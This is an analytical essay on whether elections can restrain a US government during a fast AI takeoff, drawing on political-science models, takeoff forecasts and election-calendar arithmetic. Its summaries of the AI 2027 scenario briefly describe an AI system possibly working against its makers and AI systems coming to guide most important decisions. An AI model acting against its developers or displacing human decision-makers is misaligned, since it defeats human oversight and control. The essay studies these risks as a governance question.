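# Whether Elections Can Constrain a Government During a Fast AI Takeoff

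## How do elections hold a government to account, and what is a fast AI takeoff?

Electoral accountability is the restraint on officeholders that comes from voters' power to remove them. Most democracies hold a general election for a given office every two to five years, an interval called the electoral cycle. A fast AI takeoff is a rise in the ability of AI systems, within months, from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond people at nearly all cognitive work. If one happens, a government may have to make major decisions about it between two elections, and voters may have a say only after those decisions have taken effect.

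Suppose that in December 2026, a month after the midterm elections for Congress, the US government takes control of the country's most capable AI company and orders it to use all its computers to design better AI. A takeoff follows that lasts ten months and is over by October 2027. The next regular federal election is on 7 November 2028, thirteen months later. Voters can still turn against the president's party then, but the decision will be long past, and the government will have had the most powerful technology in the world for a year. Whether such a vote constrains anyone depends on how elections constrain governments in ordinary times.

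### Sanctioning and selection

*Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 1999) defines accountability as a relation in which one party has an understood obligation to act on another's behalf, and the other can reward or punish it for how it does so. In this sense, employees are accountable to their employers, chief executives to their boards, and elected politicians to voters. Voters are in a weaker position than most employers because each has only one vote every few years.

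Voters can use their vote as a penalty, which political scientists call sanctioning. *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, 1999) sets out the standard account. Citizens settle on a standard of performance, such as rising incomes, safe streets or even the national team's qualifying for the World Cup, and vote against the incumbent (the person or party in office when the election comes) if the government falls short. This is retrospective voting, in which citizens judge the government's performance rather than candidates' promises. The incumbent wants to stay in office, so they guess at the standard and try to meet it. Sanctioning therefore influences the government before the election, because the government expects voters to judge it.

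Voters can also use elections for selection, which means choosing the candidate who seems more honest, more competent or closer to their own views. Selection improves government by changing who governs, so it works even if nobody is afraid of losing. But it comes too late to prevent anything the previous government has already done. In the example above, electing a better government in November 2028 could not have restrained the one in office in December 2026, though the fear of losing that election might have.

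A related idea is that voters choose a programme, and the winner then has a mandate to carry it out. This is a weak means of control because no democracy legally binds its representatives to their platforms, as Przeworski and colleagues point out. Courts in several countries have rejected citizens' suits against governments that broke specific promises. A party could win an election on a pledge to go slowly with AI, drop the pledge a month later, and face no electoral penalty until the next vote.

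Sanctioning and selection also conflict, because voters use the same vote for both. An incumbent who might lose to an attractive challenger regardless of their record has less reason to govern well. In the extreme case that Przeworski and colleagues describe, voters always believe the challenger is better, so incumbents never win re-election and take what they can while in office. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) identifies a second conflict. Strong incentives can make results a poorer guide to what kind of politician produced them, so voters choose less well.

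More recent theory gives somewhat more reason for hope, but only over the long run. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who watch an officeholder's performance and repeatedly decide whether to replace them. Some politicians always make an effort, and others shirk when it pays. Good long-run outcomes are always possible in this model. Under some economic conditions, however, the threat of replacement never fully disciplines the opportunists, and selecting good politicians matters more than giving bad ones an incentive to work. The long-run result is reassuring for a country with many elections ahead, but a takeoff that lasts months leaves time for one at most, and the result gives little assurance about a single vote.

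### What elections need in order to work

Both mechanisms rest on the same four conditions:

1. Voters learn what the government did, and enough about the circumstances to judge it.
2. A vote comes in time. It has to be close enough that the government cares about it when deciding, and early enough that the winners take office while the matter is still open.
3. The vote decides who governs: the losers leave and the winners get the actual powers of office.
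4. The winners can change course.

Even without AI, governments know things that voters don't, such as how hard a foreign state is bargaining. This makes it hard for voters to set the right standard for re-election. If the standard is demanding and circumstances turn out badly, the government cannot meet it and has no electoral reason to try, while a lenient standard in good circumstances can be met with little effort. During a takeoff, voters might not know how far behind a foreign rival is. Rushing ahead could look reckless if the rival were two years behind and prudent if it were two weeks behind. The government would probably know the gap, and Przeworski and colleagues note that representatives also decide what citizens may know about government actions.

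Even a voter who knows everything about the past term may misjudge it. Przeworski and colleagues imagine a government that makes the economy grow by felling every tree in the country. Voters live very well until the election, but have no trees left afterwards. They need to assess the state in which the government leaves the country, but can directly observe only how the term went.

Przeworski and colleagues put the average term at 3.7 years for legislatures and 3.9 for presidents, and they found no democratic constitution that let voters recall a national government midway. Citizens have decent reasons to grant a government some latitude and judge it on a fixed date, since legislators need room to deliberate and learn, and no platform can cover every change of circumstances. But this arrangement depends on not too much going wrong between elections, and a fast takeoff could begin and end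 in that time.

Elections can hold a government to account only where the vote decides who governs, so the question applies only to countries with competitive elections, and in practice mostly to the United States. The claim that elections make governments serve the public has always been conditional on free contests, wide participation and political liberties. In countries where the ruling party cannot lose, such as China, elections do not restrain the government even without a takeoff.

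Selection depends on winners being able to change course, since electing better people does little good if the outcome is already settled. Sanctioning depends on this less, because a government can fear defeat over a decision that nobody could undo. But politicians want policies as well as jobs, and one who makes a hard-to-reverse decision (one that a later government could undo only with great difficulty, or not at all) keeps the policy even after losing office. The threat of defeat then restrains such a politician only through the wish to stay in office.

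### What makes a takeoff fast

AI research is cognitive work. People think of a change to a system, write the code, run an experiment and interpret the result. Once AI systems can do this about as well as people, a developer can run many of them at once, day and night, to build better AI. The improved systems then do the next round of research faster or better. This feedback loop is the main reason to think a takeoff could be short. The takeoff window is the months that the takeoff lasts.

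*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the argument in terms of growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The total cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. This hardly affects total research effort while AI's share is tiny, but once that share rivals the human share, the growth rate of the total jumps towards the AI rate.

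Several trends lay behind the AI figure. Developers were increasing the computation used in the largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these multiply to more than tenfold a year, and improvements made after the main training run added roughly another factor of three, for a total above thirtyfold. People did nearly all of the research behind these trends. The loop starts when AI takes over that research, and it would speed up progress in algorithms first, because better software doesn't require a new factory.

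A made-up example shows how much the loop matters. Suppose it takes ten steps to get from human-level AI research to vastly superhuman AI, and the first step takes six months. If every step takes six months, the whole process takes five years, which is longer than a presidential term. If each step instead takes half as long as the one before, the process takes just under twelve months.

The halving is not guaranteed. Easy discoveries tend to come first, so each step may be harder than the last, and many experiments need scarce chips no matter how clever the researchers are. The takeoff is fast only if AI researchers improve faster than their problems get harder. Forecasters disagree about whether this will happen, and some expect the same rise to take several years or even decades.

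The effects on the rest of the world would also lag behind the AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, with the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where research depends on drug trials or large physics experiments. That is roughly a tenfold speedup, which would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to about 31 hours. Even at that pace, which is slow compared with a takeoff of months, a four-year term would contain about forty years of technical change at the old rate.

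Institutions don't speed up to match AI progress. One example in the paper is the US drug regulator, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. That rule may help explain why the key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, despite the pandemic. Election dates are at least as rigid, because US federal law fixes them years in advance.

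### Whom would voters be judging?

The leading AI project is the company, agency or joint effort with the most capable AI systems. In December 2026 private US companies hold that position, and voters have no direct control over them. In Fearon's terms, a chief executive answers to a board, and the board answers to shareholders. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, objected that "a few people at very few companies" were making the choice to build AI as capable as people. They added that public input is no substitute for democratic control, because a company that invites it still controls the agenda. Elections can affect these companies only through the government, and what voters can fairly blame the government for depends on its relation to the project.

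Under government ownership, officials run the project themselves, as the US government ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. This arrangement makes it clearest to voters whom to hold responsible, because the government makes every decision about the project. The US government does not own or run the country's leading AI companies in this way.

Under direction, which is looser, the company keeps its systems and the government steers it with laws, orders or contracts. This makes it harder to tell who is responsible, because each side can blame the other. The US government directs AI companies mainly as a customer. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, ordering agencies to adopt commercial AI faster and to make sure the systems they field are controllable, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive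 on AI* (2026). He also ordered them to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policy, with waivers of at most a year, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. This gives the government leverage over companies that want its business, but much less control than it would have if it could tell them what to train or when to stop.

Outside procurement, the government has relied on companies' promises. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord had no enforcement mechanism and that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

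With privileged access, the government sees or uses the most capable systems before others do but doesn't decide how companies build them. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary scheme of this kind, in which developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Voters can hold a government with such access responsible for what it knew and what it did about it, but this is harder than holding it responsible for an order it gave, particularly since the tests for deciding which models the scheme covers are classified.

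The newest body involved is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort on AI, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Voters therefore know that the task force is the president's. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are members, and that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility.

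The Super Intelligence Force has little formal power so far. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents, and one of them is building a system through which laboratories can report breaches and hacks. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the first official meeting, on 15 October, covered no new laws or rules. The 120 days end in February 2027, three months after the midterms and twenty-one months before the next federal election. If the report leads the government to take much firmer control of the leading AI project, that will happen near the start of an electoral cycle.

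## Would an election fall within a fast takeoff?

An election would probably not fall within a takeoff that lasts less than a year. The United States elects a president every 48 months, so a nine-month takeoff that started on a random date would have about a 19% chance of including a presidential election. A three-year takeoff would have a 75% chance. The answer depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts, and forecasts range from a few months to more than a decade.

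### How long might a takeoff last?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the best human programmers' work on AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By August, its AI can do the same for every other kind of AI research task. In December, it has superintelligence, an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The takeoff lasts nine months if counted from March, or four if counted from August.

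AI 2027 estimates how long each step would take human researchers working alone, then shortens that time by the speed-up it expects from AI. In its scenario, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. AI 2027 describes the speed as very uncertain and would expect a slower takeoff if the superhuman coder came later.

In December 2025 the same group replaced this method with a fuller model that predicts a slower takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) first predicts when AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. It extends a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which is tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It then estimates how quickly AI would gain "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. After that, the speed of the takeoff depends largely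 on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

In the group's older model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved, so AI would also need more chips to keep up the pace. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations.

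Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. Both are higher than the model's own figures (26% and 43%), partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from before the group's latest update, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten. On this view, a takeoff of months was a serious possibility, but a longer one was more likely.

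In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much AI progress would speed up once AI had fully automated AI research. They based their estimates on the rate at which developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20%. Three years of progress might well fall short of superintelligence, so these figures also leave room for a takeoff that lasts longer than a year.

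In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors, which took about forty years. If AI follows this pattern, voters will have many chances to respond to its effects on jobs, schools and hospitals.

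This argument seems right about much of the economy, but it is less reassuring about the decisions a government would make during a takeoff. An intelligence agency could use a superhuman hacking system without waiting for hospitals to adopt AI. A decision to keep training a dangerous system takes effect straight away, however slowly the resulting products reach everyone else.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

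At least one leading company has sped up its AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

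The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

A doubled pace is still far below the year of progress per week in AI 2027. Whether it leads there depends on whether the acceleration causes further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

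Davidson, the Forethought researcher, is more cautious about that step. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings moved him strongly towards expecting early automation, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. Research had roughly doubled in speed without running out of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

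There is also a more ordinary explanation for the doubling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that began that year, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may have got the same gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. A one-off gain of this kind would be little evidence for or against a feedback loop.

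A similar dispute concerns the pretraining loss that OpenAI has published for 13 of its models. The loss measures how well each model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got two years of gains from ordinary human research at once. Pretraining loss also covers only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it doesn't depend on the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

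This evidence makes an early start to a takeoff more likely, but it is weaker evidence of how long the takeoff would last. The case for a takeoff lasting months still rests mostly on models whose key numbers nobody has measured well.

### The chance of a vote during the takeoff

Suppose a takeoff lasts T months and elections are held every L months, with T shorter than L. The takeoff contains an election only if it starts in the T months before election day. If it is equally likely to start at any point in the electoral cycle, the probability that it contains an election is T/L.

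If a nine-month takeoff is equally likely to start at any point in the election cycle, the chance that it contains a US presidential election is 9/48, or 19%. Americans also elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years, so the chance that it contains any regular federal election is 9/24, or 38%. For a UK parliament that runs its full five years, the chance of a general election during the takeoff is 9/60, or 15%, though prime ministers can call elections earlier.

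The winners of an election also have to take office before the takeoff is over. The handover gap is the time between the election and the day they take office. A new US president waits about two and a half months, from early November until 20 January, and the outgoing president keeps the full legal powers of the office until then. A new Congress takes office on 3 January. In Britain, a new prime minister usually takes over the day after a clear result. The gap can be much longer where parties have to negotiate a coalition. Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its June 2010 election, twice as long as the whole takeoff in AI 2027.

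The probability that an election is held and a new government takes office during the takeoff is (T − d)/L, where d is the handover gap. For a president and a nine-month takeoff, this is 6.5/48, or about 14%. The table repeats the calculation for other takeoff lengths, with a gap of 2.5 months for the president, two months for Congress and none for Britain.

| Length of takeoff | Contains a US presidential election | Winner also takes office in time | Contains any regular US federal election | New Congress also sits in time | Contains a UK election (five-year cycle) |
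|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 1% | 13% | 4% | 5% |
| 9 months | 19% | 14% | 38% | 29% | 15% |
| 18 months | 38% | 32% | 75% | 67% | 30% |
| 36 months | 75% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A new president could also take office during the takeoff after winning an election just before it began. This adds about five percentage points to the probability for a nine-month takeoff, but people would have voted before seeing any of the takeoff.

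Even the 14% figure holds only if voters know what is going on from the first day. In AI 2027, the public first learns from a leak in October 2027 that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers. By then the takeoff is seven months old and has two months left. That is shorter than the handover gap, so a new president elected the day after the leak could not have taken office before superintelligence arrived.

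The gap between an election and the inauguration matters more as AI progress gets faster. At the rate that OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, the 74 days between the November 2028 election and the inauguration would contain about ten years of algorithmic progress. A defeated president could approve the training of a new system, hand it to the armed forces and see the results before leaving office. A nine-month takeoff would overlap with the period between a presidential election and an inauguration in about 24% of cases, which is more often than it would include the election itself. In some of these cases, the president or the president's party would have won the election.

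Nobody knows T, so a single row of the table can mislead. Lifland's forecasts from before November 2026 allow a rough average. Suppose that takeoffs of under a year (30%) last eight months, those of one to three years (another 30%) last two years, and all longer ones contain a presidential election. The overall chance of an election during the takeoff is then about 60%. Takeoffs of under a year account for only five of those 60 percentage points. An election would therefore probably fall within a slow takeoff but not within a fast one.

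### The calendar for a takeoff in 2027

The formula is meant for someone who has no idea when a takeoff might start, so anyone who expects one soon can check the election calendar instead. No regular federal election falls between the midterms in November 2026 and the presidential election in November 2028. The takeoff in AI 2027 runs from March to December 2027, so it starts about two months after the new Congress takes office and ends eleven months before the next federal election. Some states hold elections in 2027, and special elections can fill single seats in Congress, but neither can replace the president.

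The team that wrote the scenario now thinks its dates are about right, after previously expecting things to take longer. As recently as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They changed their forecasts because of METR's estimate for Anthropic, which by their calculation puts AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario.

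If they are right, the time until the next election depends on the month the takeoff begins. A takeoff that began on 1 January 2027 would have to last 22 months to reach the 2028 election and almost 25 to reach the January 2029 inauguration. One that began on 31 December 2027 would have to last a little over ten months to reach the election and almost thirteen to reach the inauguration. A nine-month takeoff that began at any time in 2027 would have a 0% chance of including a regular federal election, compared with 38% for one that began at a random time.

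An early takeoff may also be a fast one. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, 17% of all runs had doublings that sped up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model, compared with about 35% of runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. This link comes partly from the project's assumptions about how different research skills improve together. Kokotajlo doubted it, arguing that a late takeoff could also be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. If the link holds, a takeoff would be shortest in the years when it could most easily fall between elections.

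The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using OpenBrain's suspect system. In the "race" ending, which the authors wrote first and based on what seemed most plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. They write that December 2027 is then probably the last month in which people have a realistic chance of controlling their future. The story continues through 2028 to a sham peace deal in 2029 without mentioning a presidential election. One presumably takes place, but AI systems already guide most important decisions by then, so the result does not affect the plot.

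The other ending, which begins with a 6–4 vote to slow down, covers the election at some length. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending and seven months before the general election. The primaries therefore fall within the takeoff, but the general election doesn't. The vice president is trailing badly in March and campaigns on having stopped OpenBrain from building something dangerous. The committee gives both major parties equal access to its AI. The vice president takes the lead after a peace deal with China in July and wins easily in November.

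Voters in this ending get a real choice, but it comes after the main decisions. The committee has chosen to slow down, the president has merged the leading US projects, and the AI systems have negotiated the treaty with China. The challenger argues that Congress, rather than an unelected committee, should control the AI, but loses the election. A win in November would have put the challenger in office in January 2029, nine months after superintelligence.

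AI 2027 is an imagined scenario, so it is not evidence that a real election would go the same way. It does show that people who thought hard about a fast takeoff, and were free to make the story more hopeful, still ended up with the general election outside the takeoff in both versions.

### Could a government choose the timing?

The formula assumes that the takeoff starts at a random point in the electoral cycle, but a government that controls the leading AI project might be able to choose when it starts. A nine-month takeoff would avoid a presidential election if it started in any of 39 months of the 48-month presidential cycle. In the other nine months, the government could wait until after the vote, so being able to delay by up to nine months would cut the chance of an election during the takeoff from 19% to zero.

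A president might equally want the takeoff to come before an election, so that voters see new medicines and rising incomes first. Or a president who expected to lose might hurry to finish the takeoff before the handover. Any of the three motives would make the real odds differ from the formula's, and two of them would bring the takeoff closer to a vote without giving voters much more say over it.

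But control over timing has limits. Waiting nine months risks losing the lead if a rival is close behind. In AI 2027, the leading Chinese project trails OpenBrain by two months when the committee votes, and OpenBrain loses its lead when it slows down. Private companies also run the leading projects in the real United States, so the president can encourage or obstruct them but can't simply choose a start date.

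A government would also struggle to tell when the takeoff had begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, although METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low. If a company with full access to its own data can be unsure whether it has crossed such a threshold, a White House with less access could hardly time the takeoff around an election.

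## Can the prospect of a later election restrain a government now?

An election after a takeoff could still influence what the government does during it, because sanctioning works through leaders' fear of losing. If the US government took over the leading AI company in December 2026, it would face voters 23 months later. Whether that prospect would make the president more careful depends on what leaders stand to gain and lose, and whether they think voters will notice.

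### Two models of electoral control

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models an officeholder who cares mainly about personal gain. The officeholder earns a salary and "political income", such as campaign contributions from contractors whom the government overpays. More public spending brings more political income, so the officeholder wants to spend more than voters want. Voters respond by setting a ceiling on spending and re-electing only officeholders who stay below it.

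The officeholder then compares two losses. Respecting the ceiling means giving up some political income this term. Breaking it means losing the office, and everything it pays, next term. The officeholder respects the ceiling if

M − A < e^(−rτ) × (M + P − O)

M is the most political income the officeholder could take, A is the amount they can still take under the ceiling, P is the salary, O is what they would earn outside politics, r is their yearly discount rate and τ is the length of a term in years. The factor e^(−rτ) discounts the loss of office because it comes a full term later.

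Voters want A to be as low as possible, but if they set it too low, the officeholder takes M and leaves. With a discount rate of 5% and a salary equal to outside pay, the lowest A that prevents this is about 18% of M for a four-year term and about 10% for a two-year term. Shorter terms therefore give voters more control in this model. Allowing for the cost of holding elections, Barro roughly estimates that the best term is two to three years.

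Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, drops the assumption that voters can see what the officeholder does. The officeholder learns how favourable circumstances are (θ) and then chooses how much effort to make (a). Voters see only the result, a × θ, and re-elect the officeholder if it reaches a target, K. Reaching the target takes K/θ units of effort, so it is harder when circumstances are unfavourable. The officeholder makes that effort only if the discounted benefit of staying in office is at least as great as the burden of the effort. Otherwise they make no effort, because any result below the target loses the election.

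Suppose the target is 6 and staying in office is worth at most four units of effort. If circumstances are worth 3, the officeholder needs two units to reach the target and makes the effort. If circumstances are worth 1, they would need six units, so they give up. In the simplest version of Ferejohn's model, the officeholder gives up half the time.

Gieczewski and Li (2023) corrected an error in Ferejohn's solution in a comment that shares his paper's title, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Voters do better if they set a demanding target at first and relax it in later terms, because the prospect of easier re-elections makes office more valuable from the first term. In their simplest case, the officeholder still gives up on the target half the time in the first term, but this falls towards 32% in later terms. The improvement depends on a long series of future elections, which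 a country in a fast takeoff can't count on.

Ferejohn also shows how a government could escape control by dividing voters. If people vote only on what they personally received, the officeholder can reward just the majority that demands the least, and voters outside it have to lower their demands to get anything. In the model, this competition continues until nobody gets anything and the officeholder is free to do as they like. Voters regain control if they all judge the officeholder by a shared measure, such as national income. A government that could hand out the profits of advanced AI would have plenty of opportunity to divide voters this way.

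### When does the threat work?

Both models compare a gain now with a penalty later. In simplified form, a leader forgoes a gain R if

s · δ^t · Δp · W ≥ R

W is the value of office to the leader, and Δp is how much the decision would lower their chance of re-election. The vote is t years away, and δ is the yearly discount factor, which is the value of a benefit a year from now relative to the same benefit today. The chance that the election will still decide who governs is s. Barro explicitly assumes that the officeholder has no control over the conduct of elections, which amounts to setting s at 1.

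To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose W = 10, Δp = 0.3, δ = 0.9, t = 1.5 and R = 1. If s = 1, the left side is about 2.6, so the leader holds back. If s = 0.2, it is about 0.5, and the leader takes the gain. With these numbers, the threat no longer restrains the leader once s falls below about 0.39. The table shows how the result changes with the numbers.

| Case | Expected penalty | Gain | Does the leader hold back? |
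|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers, with s = 1 | 2.6 | 1 | Yes |
| s falls to 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| The vote is four years away | 2.0 | 1 | Yes |
| Δp falls to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | No |
| R rises to 3 | 2.6 | 3 | No |
| s = 0.7, Δp = 0.2 and R = 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | No |

In this example, an ordinary leader would still hold back even if the vote were four years away. But leaders who expect AI to transform the world within a year might care much less about anything after that. If that lowered δ to 0.4, the penalty would be about 0.8 even with s = 1 and the vote only 18 months away.

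A fast takeoff would probably have a larger effect on R. In Barro's model, competitive bidding and civil service rules limit how much an officeholder can take, but they would do little to limit what a leader could gain from superhuman hacking, surveillance or weapons design. R also includes goals that the leader thinks are good, such as beating a foreign rival to superintelligence. A leader who believes the country's survival is at stake may willingly lose an election over it.

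W could rise too, which might strengthen the restraint. Barro notes that voters have more control when officeholders expect the office to become more lucrative, because they then have more to lose. A presidency that directed superintelligent AI would be worth a great deal. But that would also give a leader more reason to stop the election from removing them, which would lower s. In the example, doubling W to 20 only just makes up for a fall in s from 1 to 0.2.

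The value of s depends on whether the government could postpone the vote or refuse to leave office. The value of Δp depends on whether voters learn about the decision, blame the government for it and still care about it on election day.

### How leaders behave when they cannot run again

Term limits offer a test of whether the threat of losing an election restrains leaders. A leader who can't run again doesn't face that threat, so if it works, leaders in their last term should behave worse.

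Brazil provides some of the best evidence. From 2003, its federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses these audits to compare 270 first-term mayors with 206 second-term mayors, who couldn't run for a third consecutive term. Corruption accounted for 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. After adjusting for other differences, the paper found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less.

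Ferraz and Finan tested whether second-term mayors were more corrupt simply because they were better politicians, and perhaps better at stealing. They compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. They also compared places where the incumbent had barely won the previous election with places where the incumbent had barely lost. The difference in corruption remained in both cases. They couldn't entirely rule out that mayors learn to be corrupt over time, but learning alone wouldn't explain why the difference was larger in places with competitive elections.

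The possibility of re-election had much less influence on violations that voters were unlikely to notice, such as awarding a contract with too few bidders. This is worrying for a takeoff, because many important decisions about an AI project would be at least as hard for voters to notice as a badly run bidding process.

However, first-term and second-term mayors behaved much the same where there were local media or public prosecutors. Where there were no local media, the prospect of re-election cut corruption by nine percentage points. Scrutiny from other institutions apparently restrained mayors whom voters could no longer punish.

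The evidence from US governors is less clear. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that binding term limits affected taxes and spending under Democratic governors. But when they extended their data to the mid-1990s, the effect had gradually disappeared.

One explanation, from *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011), is that nearly a third of states had switched from one-term to two-term limits, so more of the later term-limited governors had already won re-election. Voters had removed some of the less competent governors before they reached a final term, which hid the effect of no longer facing re-election.

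To separate the effect of incentives from that of selection, Alt and colleagues compared governors in the same term, some of whom could run again and some of whom couldn't. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again. They then compared term-limited governors in different terms and found that better selection had an effect of about the same size. Only the incentive effect could change how a leader already in office handles a takeoff.

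Leaders who can't run again may have more room to follow their own aims, which don't always involve spending more or taking more risks. Lopes da Fonseca (2020), in *Lame Ducks and Local Fiscal Policy*, found that term-limited mayors in Portugal followed more conservative fiscal policies than mayors who could run again, mainly because of right-leaning mayors. A leader free of the electoral threat could either speed up AI development or slow it down against voters' wishes.

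### Would a president in a final term care?

Donald Trump is in much the same position as a second-term mayor. The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and he won in 2016 and 2024. His own W in the 2028 election is therefore zero, so he needs another reason to care about the result.

One possible reason is his party. Barro suggests that parties may help control politicians in their last term, for example by giving appointments to those who behaved well. In Ferejohn's model, the competitors are long-lived parties, which have to keep their own officeholders in line. Parties have a reason to do this. In an earlier draft of their study, *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Besley and Case (1993) found that the Democratic party appeared to suffer at the polls after a Democratic governor's last term.

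But the same research suggests that party discipline is incomplete. Democratic governors still changed their policies when they couldn't run again, even though this seems to have hurt the party later. A party also has less to offer a president than a governor or mayor, because a president has already held the highest office in the country.

In the starting example, the expected penalty was 2.6 for a leader who wanted to keep the office personally. If a term-limited president cares 30% as much about the party's victory, the penalty falls to about 0.8, too little to outweigh a gain of 1. Under the simplified condition, the president would have to care at least 39% as much to be restrained, even if the election were certain to decide who governs. If s were 0.7, the figure would rise to 56%.

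Other Republicans have more at stake. Every House member who wants another term has to run in 2028, and some members of the administration may hope to run for president. They can press the president to be careful, and Congress can withhold money or pass laws. But a president who acts through orders and contracts doesn't need their votes for each decision. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force a month before midterms in which he wasn't a candidate. The timing is consistent with concern for his party but doesn't establish his motive.

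A president may also care about their legacy. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) adds this motive to the usual desire to hold office. It could make a president more careful if they feared being remembered for a disaster, but it could equally make them hurry if they wanted superintelligence to arrive before they left office.

### Shorter terms do not always improve behaviour

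Barro's model implies that more frequent elections give voters more control. Some of the best evidence on term length points the other way.

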